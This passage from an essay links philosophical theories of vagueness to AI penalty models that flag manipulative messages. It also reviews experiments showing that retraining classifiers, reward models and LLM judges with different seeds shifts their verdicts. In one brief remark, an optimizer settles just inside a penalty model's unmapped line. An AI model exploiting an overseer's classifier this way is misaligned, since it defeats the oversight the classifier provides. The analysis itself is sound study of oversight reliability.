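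On the remaining reading, 0.4 is the probability that message 50 has crossed a hidden line. Iacona and Iaquinto's account also allows this, because it gives each sentence a credibility, the degree to which it is rational to accept it. They calculate credibility from the precisifications that someone could reasonably believe to fit the word's meaning. An epistemicist can accept this and add that only one precisification is correct. "Message 50 is manipulative" would then be either true or false, even though its credibility is 0.4.

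Shares of precisifications and credibilities obey the same laws of probability, so no pattern in a classifier's scores could show which of them the scores represent. If there is a hidden line, someone who knew everything would replace message 50's score of 0.4 with 0 or 1, but if 0.4 is a share of precisifications, they would keep it because there is nothing further to find out.

### Whether sharpening changes the subject

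Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that a precisification of "manipulative" changes the word's meaning. On their view, it is part of the word's meaning that message 50 is a borderline case. A predicate that settles message 50 must therefore mean something else, and we can learn nothing about manipulation from how it classifies that message. According to Dinis, they do not dispute the mathematics and call their objections "philosophical rather than logical".

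A riddle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this. If you cut one head off a two-headed man, have you decapitated him? You can make the answer "yes" by stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but that changes the question, even though the wording stays the same.

Supervaluationists can agree that each precisification on its own gives the word a new meaning, but they claim that the whole range of precisifications represents the meaning it already has. "Message 90 is manipulative" is true because every acceptable way of finishing the definition would make it true, even if speakers have adopted none of them. I don't think this entirely answers a related complaint from the philosopher Michael Tye, that a sentence isn't true now just because it would be true once somebody had made its words precise. The complaint is most pressing for "Message 50 is manipulative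 or it is not", since the whole sentence is true under all five cut-offs, but which half makes it true depends on the cut-off.

The objection matters in practice for a penalty model because its developer does pick one precisification. Suppose training leads a system to send message 52 every time, and the developer announces that it does not manipulate anyone. Her claim is true if the cut-off is 52, 57 or 63 and false if it is 44 or 48, so in the ordinary sense of "manipulate" it is neither true nor false. She could truthfully say that the system sends nothing definitely manipulative. She could also say that she counted only messages above 52 as manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a speaker who admits to departing from ordinary usage no longer has to defend the exact cut-off.

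### Whether the theory collapses into epistemicism

Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, argues that supervaluationists cannot keep their account of truth. It seems trivial that "Message 50 is manipulative" is true if and only if message 50 is manipulative, and that the same goes for "Message 50 is not manipulative". Supervaluationists also accept that message 50 either is manipulative or is not. Together, these claims imply that one of the two sentences is true, so borderline cases cannot fall in a gap between truth and falsity.

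A supervaluationist can either give up the trivial-looking principle or stop equating truth with truth on every admissible precisification. Williamson thinks that if she does the latter, "definitely" loses its connection with truth. He concludes that "nothing remains articulate" of supervaluationism, because borderline cases can then be understood only as epistemicists understand them, as cases where speakers cannot know whether the word applies.

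Roberts stops equating the two and denies that this makes him an epistemicist. He holds that "Message 50 is manipulative" is either true or false, and that exactly one message is the last acceptable one, but that nothing settles which. The facts that give words their meanings, such as how people use them, ensure that "manipulative" divides the messages into two groups, but they don't determine which of several close divisions it makes. An epistemicist thinks those facts do determine the division, in a way nobody can trace. Roberts says even God could not know where the division falls, because there is nothing to know.

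He compares this to a game in which a player may announce facts about his favourite US President a little at a time, and the other players must accept them. If the player has said only that the President is from the twentieth century, the rules make it correct to say that the President was a Democrat or a Republican, but not yet correct or incorrect to say that he was a Democrat.

Roberts admits that it is puzzling to call a sentence true or false while denying that anything makes it either. He replies that supervaluationists already face the same puzzle about "Message 50 is manipulative or it is not". This shows that his position differs from epistemicism, but not that it is correct, because he assumes that the facts about usage leave the line open, which an epistemicist will deny. If Roberts is right, a developer can learn more about which lines are admissible by collecting more labels,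 but can't learn from any number of them that 52 is the correct line.

### Where the admissible lines run out

So far the admissible cut-offs have run from 30 to 70. This makes message 71 definitely manipulative and message 70 not definitely manipulative, a boundary as sharp as the one the theory was meant to avoid. It also allows a new sorites argument. Message 100 is definitely manipulative, and making such a message very slightly milder never seems to change that, so message 0 must be definitely manipulative too. Bolton (2018), in *Higher-Order Vagueness*, argues that such problems return however often a theorist solves them, because each solution introduces a new category whose edges are just as hard to find.

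Rosanna Keefe, who defends supervaluationism in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), answers that "admissible precisification" is itself vague. A cut-off of 52 is clearly admissible and one of 5 clearly isn't, but 29 may be a borderline case. This answer is consistent and removes the sharp boundary at message 71, but it explains one vague term with another, and Dinis reports the complaint that supervaluationists say little about what makes a precisification acceptable. Iacona and Iaquinto suggest that weights could model admissibility better than a yes or no, with cut-offs counting for less towards the edges. They concede that this does not solve the problem, because the weights are precise numbers that ordinary usage doesn't supply.

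The same difficulty affects the test for trained models. Anyone who automates it has to list the clear cases, and that list will have sharp boundaries of its own. If messages up to 30 count as clearly acceptable and messages from 71 up count as clearly manipulative, all five cut-offs pass. A stricter reader might consider every message up to 40 clearly acceptable and every message above 60 clearly manipulative. The cut-off of 63 would then fail, because it permits messages 61 to 63, while 44, 48, 52 and 57 would still pass. A developer who is unsure where the clear cases end therefore has some reason to avoid lines near the edge of the borderline region, but that uncertainty is not a reason to choose 52 over 48, since both pass on either list.

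Bolton concludes that no theory of what vague words mean could be strictly correct, though one may still be good, or even the best available. A developer could accept that and still use the test, since a model that flags a mild message and permits a worse one is faulty under almost any theory.

Fine has since proposed a different approach. He now thinks that vagueness belongs to a range of cases and never to a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares borderline status on this view to the bubble in a spirit level. Somebody who goes through the whole series must suspend judgement somewhere, but not about any particular message. Fine still holds that nobody can deny that message 50 is either manipulative or not. But he denies the long conjunction that says the same of every message from 0 to 100, because it implies a sharp cut-off. Williamson objects that the logic this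 requires rules out too many innocent inferences. If Fine is right, though, a penalty model is artificial because it gives a verdict on every message in the series, and moving its line from 52 to 48 would not change that.

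## Epistemicism: the learned line as a guess at a hidden one

Epistemicists hold that the penalty model's line at 52 is either right or wrong. One message in the series is the last acceptable one, though nobody can find out which, and a model that draws its line elsewhere misclassifies every message in between. In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Wright (1995) criticises this view, under which even the distinction between bald and not bald is completely sharp.

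### How use could fix an exact limit

Timothy Williamson gave the theory its best-known form in his 1994 book *Vagueness*. Because he accepts that there is a last acceptable message, he has to explain how "manipulative" acquired a limit that nobody chose. He answers that a word's meaning depends on how the whole community uses it, so any difference in meaning requires some difference in use. He doesn't think anyone could calculate the meaning from the use. *The End of Vagueness* (Kerr and Scharp 2022) quotes his suggestion that the dependence may be "unsurveyably chaotic".

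One objection is that use is too sparse and divided to fix a sharp line. Few people have called anything like message 50 manipulative, and those who have considered such messages may be evenly divided. Williamson replies that truth and falsity are not symmetrical. If use supports both sides equally, "Message 50 is manipulative" is not true, and is therefore false. But if people are also equally divided over whether message 50 is legitimate, the same rule seems to make "Message 50 is legitimate" false too, which is awkward if the two words are opposites. An epistemicist could reply that treating them as opposites is part of how people use them, but then something other than this rule has to determine which word applies to message 50.

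Epistemicists can also raise the same objection against supervaluationists, who think that the way people use a word selects a range of acceptable lines. According to Domosławski's *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes* (2022), epistemicists find it no more plausible that use selects exactly one range than that it selects exactly one line.

Williamson thinks people can understand a word even if nobody knows where its limit is, because he takes understanding a word to mean having fully learned to take part in the practice of using it. The engineer who hesitates over message 50 understands "manipulative" as well as anyone does.

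### The margin-for-error argument

The theory still has to explain why the limit is unknowable, since people discover plenty of facts that nobody chose. Williamson's explanation relies on the general principle that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. A person who correctly guesses the number of sweets in a jar, for example, doesn't know the number.

Suppose that the last acceptable message is in fact message 50, and that a reader judges message 60 to be manipulative. The argument then runs as follows:

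1. "Message 60 is manipulative" is true, because 60 is above the limit.
2. The limit depends on how people use the word, and they could easily have used it slightly differently.
3. Some of these slight differences would have put the limit at 60 or higher.
4. The reader would not have noticed the difference. She would still have accepted the sentence "Message 60 is manipulative", which would then have been false.
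5. So she could easily have been wrong.
6. Therefore she does not know that message 60 is manipulative, although it is.

More generally, suppose that slight differences in use could have moved the limit by up to m messages in either direction. For a reader to know that message n is manipulative, n must then be greater than 50 + m, and for her to know that it is not manipulative, n must be at most 50 − m. If m is 20, she can't know whether messages 31 to 70 are manipulative, and these messages are the borderline region of the series.

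The reader may be wrong in an unusual way, because she has made no mistake about the message. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, distinguishes two ways in which "Jack is bald" could have been false. Jack could have had more hair, or people could have used "bald" with a slightly stricter standard while his hair stayed the same. Only the second kind of difference explains ignorance in borderline cases, and it can do so even where the facts could not have been otherwise. For example, if 17 is a small number, it is necessarily small, but Williamson still treats it as a borderline case of "small".

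The explanation also covers higher-order vagueness. "Clearly manipulative" would have an exact limit too, and people could not know where it was, because its location would also depend on details of use that could easily have been different.

Critics have raised several objections to the argument. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* contends that it explains too little, because it does not plausibly explain our ignorance throughout a borderline area. In the series, if slight differences in use could have moved the limit by only two messages, only messages 49 to 52 would be unknowable. A reader could then know that message 60 was manipulative, even though competent readers hesitate over it. To cover the whole borderline region, differences too small for speakers to notice would have to move the limit by a fifth of the series.

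Magidor and Kearns, in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, reject the principle about knowledge, at least in the form the argument needs. They describe cases in which a belief violates the principle but still counts as knowledge. They add that even if the principle were correct, it would not show that cut-offs are unknowable. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, points to cases where people have only inexact knowledge of a quantity that has the same value in every situation close to the actual one. Williamson's argument for a margin of error does not work in these cases, because the value could not easily have been different.

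Even some epistemicists prefer another explanation. Roy Sorensen appeals to "truth-maker gaps", roughly, truths that nothing in the world makes true. He also criticizes Williamson's account, and Williamson replies in *Knowledge within the Margin for Error* (2007) that the criticism misidentifies the principles the account uses. Watson goes further in *Vagueness: Two Myths* (2026), arguing that epistemicists needn't accept sharp borderlines. He keeps the claim that every statement applying a vague word is true or false, and argues that it is compatible with the forms of tolerance our intuitions actually support.

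These objections mostly concern why we don't know where the limit is. Someone could accept all the criticisms of Williamson's explanation and still believe in a hidden limit, but she would need a different explanation of why nobody has found it.

### What majority labels could reveal

If Williamson is right, a developer can't find the hidden limit by asking enough people. He writes, "Truth-conditions cannot be reduced to the statistics of assent and dissent." In particular, he says the line between truth and falsity need not fall where majority assent begins.

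This limits what a model trained on majority labels can achieve. With enough annotators, a developer could find out exactly where majority opinion shifts, but not whether manipulation begins there, because adding annotators doesn't correct errors that people share.

Williamson illustrates shared error with the word "thin". Some people look thinner than they are, and many speakers may have mistaken ideas about what sizes are normal. Similarly, annotators who never open the engineer's log could all approve a message that hides a serious failure. The developer can correct that mistake by showing them the log. But Williamson doubts that better information would make ordinary speakers reliable judges of exactly where thinness ends, since perfect information would include more measurements and statistics than they could handle.

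Epistemicism gives the developer a new reason to prefer one line to another. For a supervaluationist, 48 and 52 fit the meaning of "manipulative" equally well. For an epistemicist, both are guesses about a fact, and some guesses are better than others even if nobody can check them. Suppose the developer thinks that the last acceptable message is equally likely to be any of those from 30 to 70. A line at 50 would then misclassify about 10.2 messages on average, a line at 52 about 10.3, and a line at 30 would misclassify 20. If passing a manipulative message is four times as bad as flagging an acceptable one, the line with the lowest expected loss is 38. These figures depend on her initial probabilities, which she can't check against the true line.

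### The concept's line and the model's line

The phrase "a line no human can see" can refer to the limit of "manipulative", if there is one, or to the limit of "flagged by this model". The second limit exists on any theory of vagueness, because a deterministic model with a fixed cut-off gives one verdict on every input. If the limit of "manipulative" is at message 50 and the model's line is at message 52, the model wrongly permits messages 51 and 52. If "manipulative" has no exact limit, the model's verdict still changes between messages 52 and 53.

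Anyone with access to the model can check its verdict on a message by running it, despite the margin-for-error argument. A reviewer who predicts that the model will flag message 55 may be right only by luck, since another training run might have put the line at 57. But once she has run the model on message 55, she no longer depends on the prediction. If the messages lie on a single scale, she can find the line in seven tests by repeatedly halving the range.

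Real messages vary in many features, so there are far too many to check. If messages varied in 20 features and each feature had ten levels, there would be 10²⁰ combinations. A reviewer who tested a million every second would need about three million years. She could take a message the model penalizes and one it doesn't, and repeatedly halve the gap between them, but this would locate only one point on the model's line. She can therefore examine the line anywhere she thinks to look, but she can't map all of it.

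This is a practical limit, and faster testing or a better understanding of the model's internal workings could ease it. Neither would reveal a hidden boundary of "manipulative", because studying the model shows only what the model does. If Williamson is right, human speakers cannot know where that boundary lies because of the way language works.

An optimizer trained against the penalty model also gets information only about the model's line. It can settle just inside that line, which no overseer has located, without learning anything about manipulation that the overseers don't know.

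### Whether technology could find the limit

Kerr and Scharp think that Williamson's claim about human ignorance is out of date. Williamson allows that a being with much greater cognitive powers than ours might know whether someone is thin in a case that is borderline for us. Kerr and Scharp conclude that the limit is unknowable only in the sense that travel to another solar system is impossible, which technology can change. They find four reasons for this ignorance in Williamson's book and reject them all.

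| Williamson's reason | Kerr and Scharp's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can survey how everyone uses a word. | Companies such as Google and Facebook collect enormous amounts of data on what people say and do, and machine learning can process it. |
| People could easily have used the word differently, which would have changed its meaning. | Meaning depends on broad patterns, such as which sentences speakers think follow from which. A few different verdicts on borderline cases would not change it. |
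| Nobody knows how use determines meaning. | Linguists' theories of meaning, together with the evidence for and against them, already describe this. |
| Use includes people's mistakes. | Someone who mistakes a window for a door still agrees that if Heather broke the window, the window broke. |

Kerr and Scharp imagine an app called the Ultimate Dictionary. You point your phone at a wall and ask whether it is mauve, and the app answers that it is lavender, taking into account the lighting and your conversation. They stress that this is a thought experiment, but argue that such an app is possible and suggest that it might consist of many classifiers. A classifier that recognises photos of cats also indicates which photos the phrase "photo with a cat" applies to. If it is right 95 per cent of the time and the average person is right 90 per cent of the time, people can learn from it.

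Kerr and Scharp add an example about orchids. Experts know a certain plant's genetics and biochemistry but can't tell from these facts whether it is an orchid. It is one because of patterns in how people use the word, and nobody has yet surveyed those patterns. An AI system trained on experts' classifications then predicts that the plant is an orchid. According to Kerr and Scharp, people now know that it is, and "orchid" has become less vague. They contrast this with a second plant, whose genetics nobody has examined. When an expert tests it and finds that it is an orchid, that is ordinary science, and the word is as vague as before.

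Kerr and Scharp say that a committed epistemicist could respond that vagueness has ended, because vagueness is ignorance that nobody can overcome and people can now overcome that ignorance. They prefer to say that epistemicism is false and that a weaker view, technological epistemicism, may be true. It holds that vagueness is ignorance that people can reduce, and perhaps eventually eliminate, by collecting more data on use and learning to process it.

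Many people find it appealing to think that a better-placed observer could settle a borderline case. In *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries*, Williams (2025) wonders whether he is procrastinating by writing a blog post, and finds it plausible that a psychologist in ideal conditions could know. He presents this as part of a puzzle because it conflicts with another tempting claim about fuzzy boundaries.

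### From clear cases to borderline ones

The second reply in the table creates a difficulty for Kerr and Scharp themselves. If fewer facts about use determine a word's meaning, the meaning is more stable, but fewer facts are available to fix an exact limit. All 41 admissible lines respect the inferences that speakers accept, so those inferences can't single out 52. Kerr and Scharp also count people's patterns of classification as relevant, but those patterns conflict over messages 31 to 70.

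They consider a related objection, that theories of meaning describe the logical structure of sentences and not exact limits. They reply that such theories assign each word a definite set of things it applies to, and that the burden of proof is now on the epistemicist. But a linguist can build a theory that assigns a definite set to "manipulative" without having any evidence for that set over one that also contains message 52.

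Accuracy on clear cases doesn't supply the missing evidence. Forty-one classifiers, one for each line from 30 to 70, would all classify messages 0 to 30 and 71 to 100 perfectly, but for every borderline message at least one would flag it and another would permit it. The cat classifier's 95 per cent figure makes sense because somebody knows which photos contain cats. A developer could even test it on blurred photos by blurring clear ones, and a good result would be a reason to trust it on other blurred photos. She has no equivalent test for message 50, because no collection of borderline messages has known answers. If she uses majority labels as the answers, she measures how well the model predicts the majority.

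The orchid example has the same weakness. People have good reason to trust a plant classifier when botanists can check its answers with genetic tests. But Kerr and Scharp stipulate that the first plant's genetics do not settle the question, so botanists can't check the answer this way. They assume, as part of the story, that the plant was an orchid all along. Someone who thinks the word's use left the matter open could say instead that experts decided to adopt the system's verdict, which made "orchid" more precise, and that the label records that decision.

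Kerr and Scharp insist that a botanist who labelled an orchid as something else would be wrong, and so would an app that learned from the label. This is plausible for orchids, because botanists classify plants partly by descent, which doesn't depend on anyone's label. "Manipulative" has no obvious equivalent of descent. People who agree on every other fact about message 50 can still disagree about whether it is manipulative. Psychologists might one day discover that pressure abruptly disrupts reasoning at a certain level, which could give "manipulative" a natural limit. Without such a discovery, a complete record of how people use the word would mainly document their disagreement.

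Both versions of epistemicism treat a hard borderline judgement as a sign of ignorance. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* describes a simple language in which this seems wrong. A speaker who finds a fruit tree must either hoot or yelp to tell another speaker about it. For some trees the choice is very hard, because the two signals are almost equally likely to mislead the listener, but she isn't ignorant of anything about the tree. An annotator who must label message 50 as 1 or 0 may be in a similar position, in which case her hesitation isn't evidence of a hidden fact.

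Kerr and Scharp think it most plausible that some vagueness is epistemic, some semantic and some metaphysical, though they don't argue for this in the paper, and they don't claim that technology would settle every case. One reddish object might be red because of patterns of use that nobody has yet surveyed. For another, people's use of "red" might not settle whether it is red, although they could have used the word more precisely. For a third, the world might be indeterminate, so that no use of the word could have settled the question. On this view, a classifier would label all three objects but could reveal the answer only for the first.

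They also expect people to accept an AI system's verdicts about words only if the system can explain them. SHAP, one method they discuss, estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to a classifier's prediction. For message 53, it might show that an invented deadline raised the score above the cut-off. That would help a developer understand the model's line, but she would still have to ask whether such a deadline makes a message manipulative.

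### Moral words

Calling a message manipulative usually means criticising it morally, which makes it harder to believe that data on how people use the word could reveal its limit. Schoenfield's *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* argues that if a robust form of moral realism is true, neither semantic nor epistemic theories can account for moral vagueness, and concludes that the vagueness is in the moral facts themselves.

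Domosławski discusses one of her examples, in which Cheryl is 150 days pregnant and doesn't know whether it is permissible to end the pregnancy. If the limit of "permissible" depends on how people use the word, it seems she could find the answer by consulting a linguist, which is an absurd way to settle a moral question. Domosławski replies that epistemicists can let other facts help determine what a word refers to. A linguist can't say what "water" refers to without knowing some chemistry, and similarly Cheryl would need to know some moral facts.

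A second problem concerns disagreement between communities. One community might call actions permissible when they satisfy Kant's ethics, and another when they satisfy utilitarianism. Many philosophers think the two communities disagree about the same thing, which would mean that a large difference in use has not changed what "permissible" refers to. But the margin-for-error argument requires even small differences in use to change what a word refers to. Domosławski concludes that epistemicists need an account on which the reference of moral words can shift slightly with use, while the words still refer to moral properties in both communities.

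Philosophers still disagree about how to explain moral vagueness. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, argues that recent objections to the epistemicist treatment fail and that sorites arguments can teach us something about ethics. Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, holds that moral vagueness is a feature of our imperfect language, and that what moral words refer to may shift with how we use them and with factors beyond our control. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, explains moral vagueness as a kind of resistance to inquiry.

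If moral facts help determine where "manipulative" stops applying, annotators could be wrong about far more than borderline messages. Domosławski points out that whole populations have been wrong about slavery. A developer who believes in such facts should expect even a complete record of how people use the word to leave out part of what determines its limit.

### Limits that move when someone looks for them

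Baumgaertner's *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals* offers another reason why people might fail to find a sharp limit. It describes a simple system that stores examples of middle-aged people and accepts anyone within a year of the range they cover. If its examples are 46, 48 and 50, it accepts ages 45 to 51. It adds each accepted age to its examples, so when a tester asks about 51, the system accepts it and the upper limit moves to 52. If she then asks about 52, the system accepts that too. If she asks about 53 instead, the system rejects it, but she still hasn't found two neighbouring ages with different verdicts.

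Baumgaertner proves a general version of this result. Suppose every test near the limit moves it by at least the distance between neighbouring cases. To find the exact limit, a tester needs the system to accept one case and reject the next. But accepting the first moves the limit outwards past the second, so the system accepts that too. If she starts with the second case and the system rejects it, the limit moves inwards and the system rejects the first as well. The limit is always sharp, but she can't locate it exactly by this method. She may still find it roughly, for instance by asking about ages a decade apart.

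He argues that people are plausibly like this. For example, when they classify colours from red to orange, they may switch labels at a different point than when they go through the same colours in reverse. Adjusting categories to recent examples can also help people keep up with a changing environment. His model describes how people sort things, and he takes no firm position on what their words mean, so it doesn't show that "manipulative" has a hidden limit. But it does weaken one argument against such a limit, that people would have found it by now.

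Baumgaertner contrasts the adaptive system with one that discards each case after classifying it. A penalty model that nobody is retraining works the second way, so testing it doesn't move its line. If developers add the test messages to the training data and retrain the model, the line may move, but they can keep a copy of the earlier model and run every test on that. They can't do the same with annotators. Someone who reads the series upwards from message 0 may switch verdicts at a higher-numbered message than someone who reads it downwards from message 100, in which case the labels will partly reflect reading order.

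## Retraining experiments: how far the line moves by chance

Training starts from random numbers, so retraining a penalty model on the same labels may move its line from message 52 to message 48. To measure this, researchers train a model many times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer derives its random choices. They drop any run that is clearly less accurate than it should be, since an inaccurate model is expected to give odd verdicts. Then they give the remaining models the same texts and count how often their verdicts conflict.

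In machine learning, a Rashomon set is all the models that are about equally accurate on a task, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Listing every model in such a set is generally infeasible, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). Retraining only samples the set, so its models may conflict in ways that no experiment has found.

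### Conflicting verdicts on the same text

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a language model 40 times to label texts as toxic or not. Each run used the same 4,601 examples from ToxiGen, a collection in which most of the toxic statements contain no slurs or swearing. Each run also used a different random seed, which set the starting weights of the model's final layer and the order of the examples. The researchers kept the 35 runs that came close enough to the accuracy of a published model. They repeated the experiment with a second model and 100,000 examples from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and kept 16 of 20 runs.

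| | ToxiGen models | Jigsaw models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs kept | 35 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Texts on which at least two models disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Texts on which the average pair disagreed | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The message series shows how the two measures differ. Suppose five runs put the line at messages 44, 48, 52, 57 and 63. At least two runs disagree about each message from 45 to 63, which is 19 per cent of the series. But two runs put the line 9.4 messages apart on average, so a pair disagrees on average about 9 per cent of the series.

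Adding a sixth run can increase the first figure but never reduce it, because two models that disagree about a message will still disagree when more are added. If each run has a 2 per cent chance of flagging some text, two runs disagree about it 4 per cent of the time. The chance that at least two disagree is 28 per cent among 16 runs and 51 per cent among 35. The gap between 34.2 and 23.9 per cent may therefore partly reflect the number of models in each group. The averages for pairs don't have this problem, and they are closer together.

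Gomez and colleagues calculate that when the ToxiGen models disagreed about a text, they typically split 86 per cent to 14, or about 30 models against 5. Their comparison of the models to judges who flip a coin in 34 per cent of cases therefore fits only if the coin is heavily biased. Their claim that nobody can identify the disputed texts by studying one model is better supported. A developer who has trained a single penalty model can see that it flags message 53, but she needs other runs to find out whether a different seed would have reversed that result.

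The effect of the seed also varied by subject. The ToxiGen models gave conflicting labels to about 35 per cent of texts targeting LGBTQ people and about 30 per cent of misogynistic or misandrist ones.

### Mistakes about clear cases

If retrained models disagreed only about borderline texts, each of them could still be a permissible way of sharpening "toxic". To test whether the disagreement is limited to such texts, Gomez and colleagues used two datasets that record each annotator's label. They called a text clear if all its annotators gave it the same label and unclear otherwise.

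The models disagreed more about the unclear texts, as one would expect if those texts score near the cut-off, where a small change in the score can reverse the verdict. But the models also disagreed about texts on which the annotators were unanimous.

When two models give opposite verdicts on a clearly toxic text, one of them is wrong, and its line is not an admissible way of making "toxic" precise. The disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong.

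Unanimous annotators don't guarantee a clear case, however. Some texts in one of the collections had only one annotator, so their labels were automatically unanimous. Even three annotators will all agree 28 per cent of the time about a text that splits the wider population 60 to 40. The other collection, WikiDetox, is better evidence because at least eight people labelled each comment, and eight people would all agree about such a text less than 2 per cent of the time. Its comments come from Wikipedia discussions, which differ from the statements in ToxiGen, so the ToxiGen models may have made some mistakes because the material was unfamiliar, but their lines would still be inadmissible.

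A model fails the strict test if it gets a single clear case wrong, so probably no trained text classifier would pass. Even the most accurate ToxiGen run got about 13 per cent of the ToxiGen test texts wrong. Some of those texts were probably borderline, and an admissible line could differ from the majority label on them, but it would be surprising if all of them were borderline. Learned lines are better described as approximations to admissible precisifications, because they may sharpen a word acceptably in many borderline cases while misclassifying some clear ones.

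Supervaluationists and epistemicists agree that a model is wrong to permit a clearly manipulative message, and disagree only about the borderline verdicts. A developer can excuse a borderline verdict by saying that something had to settle the case and that the verdict the seed produced was as permissible as any other, but she can't excuse a mistake about a clear case that way.

### Newer classifiers and language-model judges

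Reports on newer safety classifiers often give only the variation in average performance. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports F1 scores for classifiers trained with three seeds each. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Its standard deviation was between 0.1 and 2.3 points. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) also reports generally low variation across three seeds. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) varied the training data instead, using four random samples of each size. The standard deviation of the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.016 with 500 examples to 0.005 with 5,000.

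These results are reassuring about average quality, but models with similar averages can still disagree on many texts. Two yes/no classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate can disagree on as many as 20 per cent of texts if their mistakes fall on different texts. The ToxiGen runs ranged only from 83.4 to 86.8 per cent accuracy on new ToxiGen texts, yet for 28.6 per cent of those texts, at least two of the 35 models gave different answers.

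Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) compared individual answers in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, though on general language tasks and with RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019. They trained it with five seeds on each task. On average, two runs agreed on 98 per cent of answers about whether a film review was positive, but on only 68 per cent in a small test of reasoning about causes and effects. Agreement tended to be higher on tasks with more training data, although the correlation was moderate (0.41).

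A language model acting as a judge can change its verdict without any retraining. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a pilot test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts. Researchers repeated every comparison ten times with identical inputs and the randomness setting at zero. The judge was inconsistent on ten of the 50 prompts, and any two repetitions disagreed on an average of 6.4 per cent of prompts, though the same model won overall every time. These figures are close to those for the retrained Jigsaw models.

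The instability also varies between questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, had a flip rate of zero on several general-knowledge questions and 46 per cent on one coding question.

Different judges disagree more often. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), pairs of four recent models agreed on between 63 and 88 per cent of safety verdicts. Some of that disagreement comes from the models having different developers and training, rather than from chance. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning also reversed some verdicts. For any two judges, fewer than a fifth of the items that flipped for either flipped for both.

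These reversals are a problem even for borderline cases. Two wordings with the same meaning have the same admissible precisifications, or acceptable ways of drawing a sharp line. A judge that flags message 50 under one wording and permits it under the other may give an acceptable verdict each time, but it is not applying the same precisification both times.

### Ten reward models with a shared base

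A reward model has no built-in line, so researchers who retrain one usually compare scores across the retrained versions. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) report large differences among ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings.

The ten models shared one network and differed only in their output layers. The researchers first trained one reward model, built on Google's Gemma-2B, with about 50,000 comparisons between answers. They then added nine more output layers, froze the rest of the network and trained the ten output layers. Each output layer is a list of 2,048 weights that converts the network's internal features into a reward. Ten full training runs might also have learned different features, and this experiment couldn't measure those differences. But the output layers trained for only half a pass through the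 data, in small steps, so some of their disagreement may come from their random starting weights.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the models on four sets of questions covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. For each preferred answer, they calculated the variance of the ten rewards. The variance ranged from about 3 to 14 and averaged above 4 in every set. With a variance of 4, rewards typically differ from their average by about 2 points.

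These figures don't correct for the arbitrary constant in each model's rewards, so they would count two models as disagreeing even if one gave every answer 5 points more than the other. The researchers therefore also calculated the variance of the difference between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers, which the constant doesn't affect. This variance was substantial too, so the models differ in more than their constants.

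Even the corrected figures don't measure how often the models rank answers differently. If one model prefers message 20 to message 60 by 1.5 points and another prefers it by 3, they still rank the two messages the same way. Retraining can change the scale of the rewards like this. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) reports three runs of a standard reward model with accuracies between 74.3 and 74.9 per cent and average gaps between 1.45 and 1.57, a modest difference. Banerjee and colleagues show that chance affects the scores, and it may well have reversed some rankings among their ten models, but they don't count how many.

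### Training that allows for disagreement

Banerjee and colleagues also use the variance to make reinforcement learning more cautious. Training normally gives a system a reward for each answer and subtracts a charge for making the answer more probable than it was originally. They multiply the charge by the variance of the rewards, σ², so that the system tries to maximise the average of

reward − σ² × ln(new probability / original probability).

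The ordinary version used for comparison leaves out σ², so the penalty for doubling an answer's probability is always 0.69. Under the new method, the penalty is 0.69 if the variance is 1 and 2.8 if the variance is 4. An answer therefore needs a higher reward to justify the same increase in probability when the reward models disagree more about it.

They illustrate the idea with a simulated choice among three answers, in which the worst answer has the least reliable reward. Ordinary training made the system worse than choosing at random in 39 per cent of trials, compared with 0.15 per cent for the new method. They also prove that, with suitably matched limits on how far the system can change, a variance-aware method is at least as likely as an ordinary one to improve the system. The proof assumes that errors in the rewards average zero and are independent across answers.

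In the main experiments, the researchers trained 80 systems with each method in seven combinations of language model and reward source. Only one combination used the ten reward models, and there they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the truth. The average score was 0.34 with the new method and 0.31 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the variance between the trained systems fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share that did no better than the original GPT-2 fell from 29 to 5 per cent.

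In the other six combinations, a Gemini or DeepSeek model estimated the range of opinions people would have about a text's aesthetic value, and the researchers calculated a variance from its width. The average scores again barely changed, while the variance between trained systems fell by a factor of 2.5 to 9. The share that did no better than the original fell from 36 to 7 per cent in one combination, but only from 29 to 24 per cent in two others.

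It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from responding to disagreement. The ten reward models' variances were usually well above 1, so under the researchers' formulas, the new method penalizes any change several times as heavily as ordinary training does. Systems that stay closer to their starting point would probably vary less anyway. A fairer comparison would include ordinary training with a uniformly higher penalty. When the researchers narrowed the scale for aesthetic value from 1–100 to 1–10, the advantage in variance shrank from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8. That fits either explanation, because smaller variances also reduce the penalty.

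The method also uses the uncorrected variances, so reward models that gave the same result on every comparison but had different constants would still make it needlessly more cautious.

### What agreement between runs cannot show

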